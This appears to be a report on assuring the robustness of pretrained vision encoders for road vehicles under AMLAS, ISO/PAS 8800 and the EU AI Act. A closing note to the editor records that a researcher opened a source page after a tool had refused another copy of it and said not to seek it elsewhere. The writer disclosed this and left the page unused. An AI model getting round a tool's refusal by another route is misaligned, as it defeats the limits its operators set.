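Tests have to use the version that the developer will deploy, because choices that seem minor can change the results. In Koddenbrock and colleagues' study, CLIP lost 12 points on medical scans, probably because it was run with the wrong activation function. Rounding Qwen2.5-VL's numbers to save memory changed its answers on some of Erol's clean images. Tests also have to match the deployed version's image size, cropping, classifier and any fine-tuning.

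Hawkins and colleagues ask for test data that someone other than the developers has collected to try to break the model. The developers must not see this data, because they may then fix the particular failures in it without fixing the general weakness. For a camera, they suggest testing with different levels of blur, as dirt on the lens would cause, and relating the level the network tolerates to something meaningful in use. The corruption strengths in ImageNet-C and LAION-C are not linked to a particular lens in this way.

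Covering every combination of conditions is difficult even in a small task. A classifier for 43 road signs, for example, might face seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. Showing that the error rate is below 0.3% for each one would require almost 17 million pictures classified without an error. Developers therefore have to group conditions or leave gaps, and explain why that is acceptable. Scale might help most with this explanation, since web images probably include some of the missing combinations, but a supplier's total image count doesn't show which ones.

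Mathematical guarantees can replace some of this testing. Crop selection provides one for small whole-pixel shifts with any encoder. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) computes guarantees for the embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP without retraining them. It makes 10,000 randomly noised copies of each picture and uses the results to estimate how far any change within a size limit could move a smoothed version of the embedding.

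Such guarantees cover only small changes, with size typically measured by Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares of all the differences in pixel values. A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 values. If every value changes by the same amount and the total length is 1, each changes by 0.0026 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. A one-pixel shift of a detailed picture changes many values by far more, even though it looks smaller to a person. Hawkins and colleagues similarly argue that a proof that a network withstands tiny changes to the pixels of one picture is little evidence of whether it works in bad weather such as rain.

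Another approach is to assume that the vision component will make errors and protect the system from them. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts with a controller that would keep a vehicle safe if its information, such as the distance to the car in front, were perfect. A real network's estimates can have larger errors in rain and fog. The method uses a "perception contract", a bound on these errors, to correct the estimates before they reach the controller. In a much simplified version, if the network can overestimate the distance by at most 3 metres, the system subtracts 3 metres and brakes earlier. Other researchers have used perception contracts to verify lane keeping, drone landing and formation flight.

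It is then more useful to ask how large the encoder's errors get in each set of conditions. The guarantee depends on the error bound being correct, and that bound still has to come from tests. If the fog is thicker than any in the data used to set the contract, the 3-metre margin may be too small.

Because tests can't cover everything, the system also needs monitoring in use. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car whose pedestrian detector is meant for daylight. The car measures the light level and hands control back to the driver when it is too low. Engineers also keep a log of the errors they expect and design a response to each. For example, a pedestrian who vanishes for a few frames is probably hidden behind something, so the system can ignore the gap. For small shifts, a monitor could count how often an object's label changes between neighbouring frames. This would catch flickering labels,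 but the monitor would need a second source of information, such as radar, to catch an error that stays the same. The encoder's confidence is a poor substitute unless someone has tested it. The rounded Qwen2.5-VL reported very high confidence in nearly every answer, right or wrong.

### AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 and the EU's AI Act

AMLAS is guidance without legal force, but it is the most explicit of the three about robustness. Every set of requirements must cover both performance and robustness and must concern outputs that affect safety, so a general accuracy score is not enough. Hawkins and colleagues define robustness as performing well on inputs that differ from the training data but resemble it, including changes in the environment, such as a flooded road, and faults in the system, such as a failing sensor. Each requirement needs at least one test or proof, carried out with enough independence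 from the developers.

They require data to be relevant to the place of use, complete across the expected kinds of variation, accurately labelled, and balanced. In one example of relevance, every training image must have a camera position representative of the one on the vehicle, which would rule out aerial views and most web photographs. Size is not one of the four properties, although a complete dataset will often have to be large.

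AMLAS does not mention pretrained models by name. It was written in 2021, mainly for supervised learning, in which a developer trains a network on labelled data for one task. Its closest rule requires developers who reuse a dataset to explain why data collected elsewhere suit the new use and to write down their assumptions. The rule does not explicitly cover reused encoders, though extending it to them seems natural.

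The International Organization for Standardization's ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), is the main document on AI for cars and other mass-produced road vehicles. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on the product or process, so the document concentrates on principles for an assurance argument specific to each project. It therefore sets no number of images or level of accuracy above which an encoder counts as robust. Separate clauses cover assurance arguments, safety requirements, data, testing and measures during operation, and the last of these includes re-evaluating the argument periodically.

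The ISO document covers a trained model that runs in the vehicle but, according to its scope statement, doesn't go into the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. No clause title mentions pretrained or reused models, though clauses with more general titles could apply to them.

The order of work in ISO/PAS 8800 is hard to follow with a bought-in encoder. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the standard starts with the assurance argument and safety requirements, then covers data and model development. With CLIP or DINOv2, the supplier chose the data and trained the model before the carmaker had written any requirements. The carmaker can still set requirements for the finished component, but it can no longer influence the data or training that produced the encoder.

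*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 also assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component, such as a maximum error rate. The paper argues that no such targets exist for level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver must take over on request. Without a target, we can't tell whether 24 changed labels per 1,000 are too many.

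The standards divide a single image pipeline. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that a preprocessing step that doesn't use AI comes under ISO 26262, the older standard for faults in vehicle electronics, even when it is part of an AI system. The trained network comes under ISO/PAS 8800. Different reviewers could therefore assess the encoder and the code that crops and rescales its images, but the two also need to be tested together because small shifts and noise affect them jointly.

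Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, while Article 55 applies to general-purpose AI models. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal challenges and shortcomings in both. Because Article 15 applies to the finished system, showing that a supplier trained one component at large scale doesn't by itself establish compliance.

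The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the AI Act to simplify how its rules take effect. It moves the start dates of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### When the training data are secret

OpenAI released CLIP's weights but not its training data, as Weights & Biases' *A Deep Dive Into OpenCLIP from OpenAI* notes. A developer who wants to follow AMLAS with CLIP must decide whether the 400 million image-text pairs it was trained on count as development data. If they do, the developer can't show that they are relevant, complete, accurate or balanced, and can't write the required log of how they were collected. If only the developer's own labelled pictures count, the developer can provide this documentation, but the data argument leaves out nearly everything the encoder learned from. Excluding CLIP's training data is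 reasonable only if the tests make up for that gap.

Secrecy about training data also makes tests harder to trust. AMLAS requires that test data stay hidden from the developers, but a supplier that collected pictures from the web may have trained on any public photograph, including those in well-known test sets. Outsiders can't check this for CLIP. The safest remedy is to take new pictures with the product's own camera after the supplier has finished training. These pictures would also be relevant to the product, though collecting enough of them takes work.

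If an encoder's training data is secret, a reviewer also cannot find out which distortions it includes. Because LAION is public, Li and colleagues could search it for pictures resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues could remove its sketches and retrain. With a secret dataset, the reviewer cannot tell whether a good score under fog comes from many foggy training pictures or from a more general ability. The difference affects how far the reviewer should extend the result to, say, smoke. The reviewer also has to take the number of images on trust, even though it is the only evidence in the argument from scale.

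Publishing the training data makes these checks possible but doesn't make the encoder more robust. OpenCLIP was trained on public LAION data, but a one-pixel shift changed its labels more than twice as often as DINOv2's. A buyer could justify choosing an encoder with undisclosed training data over a documented one if it had better scores and enough independent tests supported it. The buyer would then need to repeat those tests whenever the supplier changed the weights, because without the data there are few other ways to find out what the change affected.

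<!-- Note to the editor: page S14 (the text of Article 15) is deliberately unused. The researcher opened it after a tool had refused another copy and said not to look for it elsewhere, and I could not establish that the refusal left the article itself open. The passage on Article 15 therefore rests on S9 and S22 and does not set out the article's wording, which the brief asked for. -->
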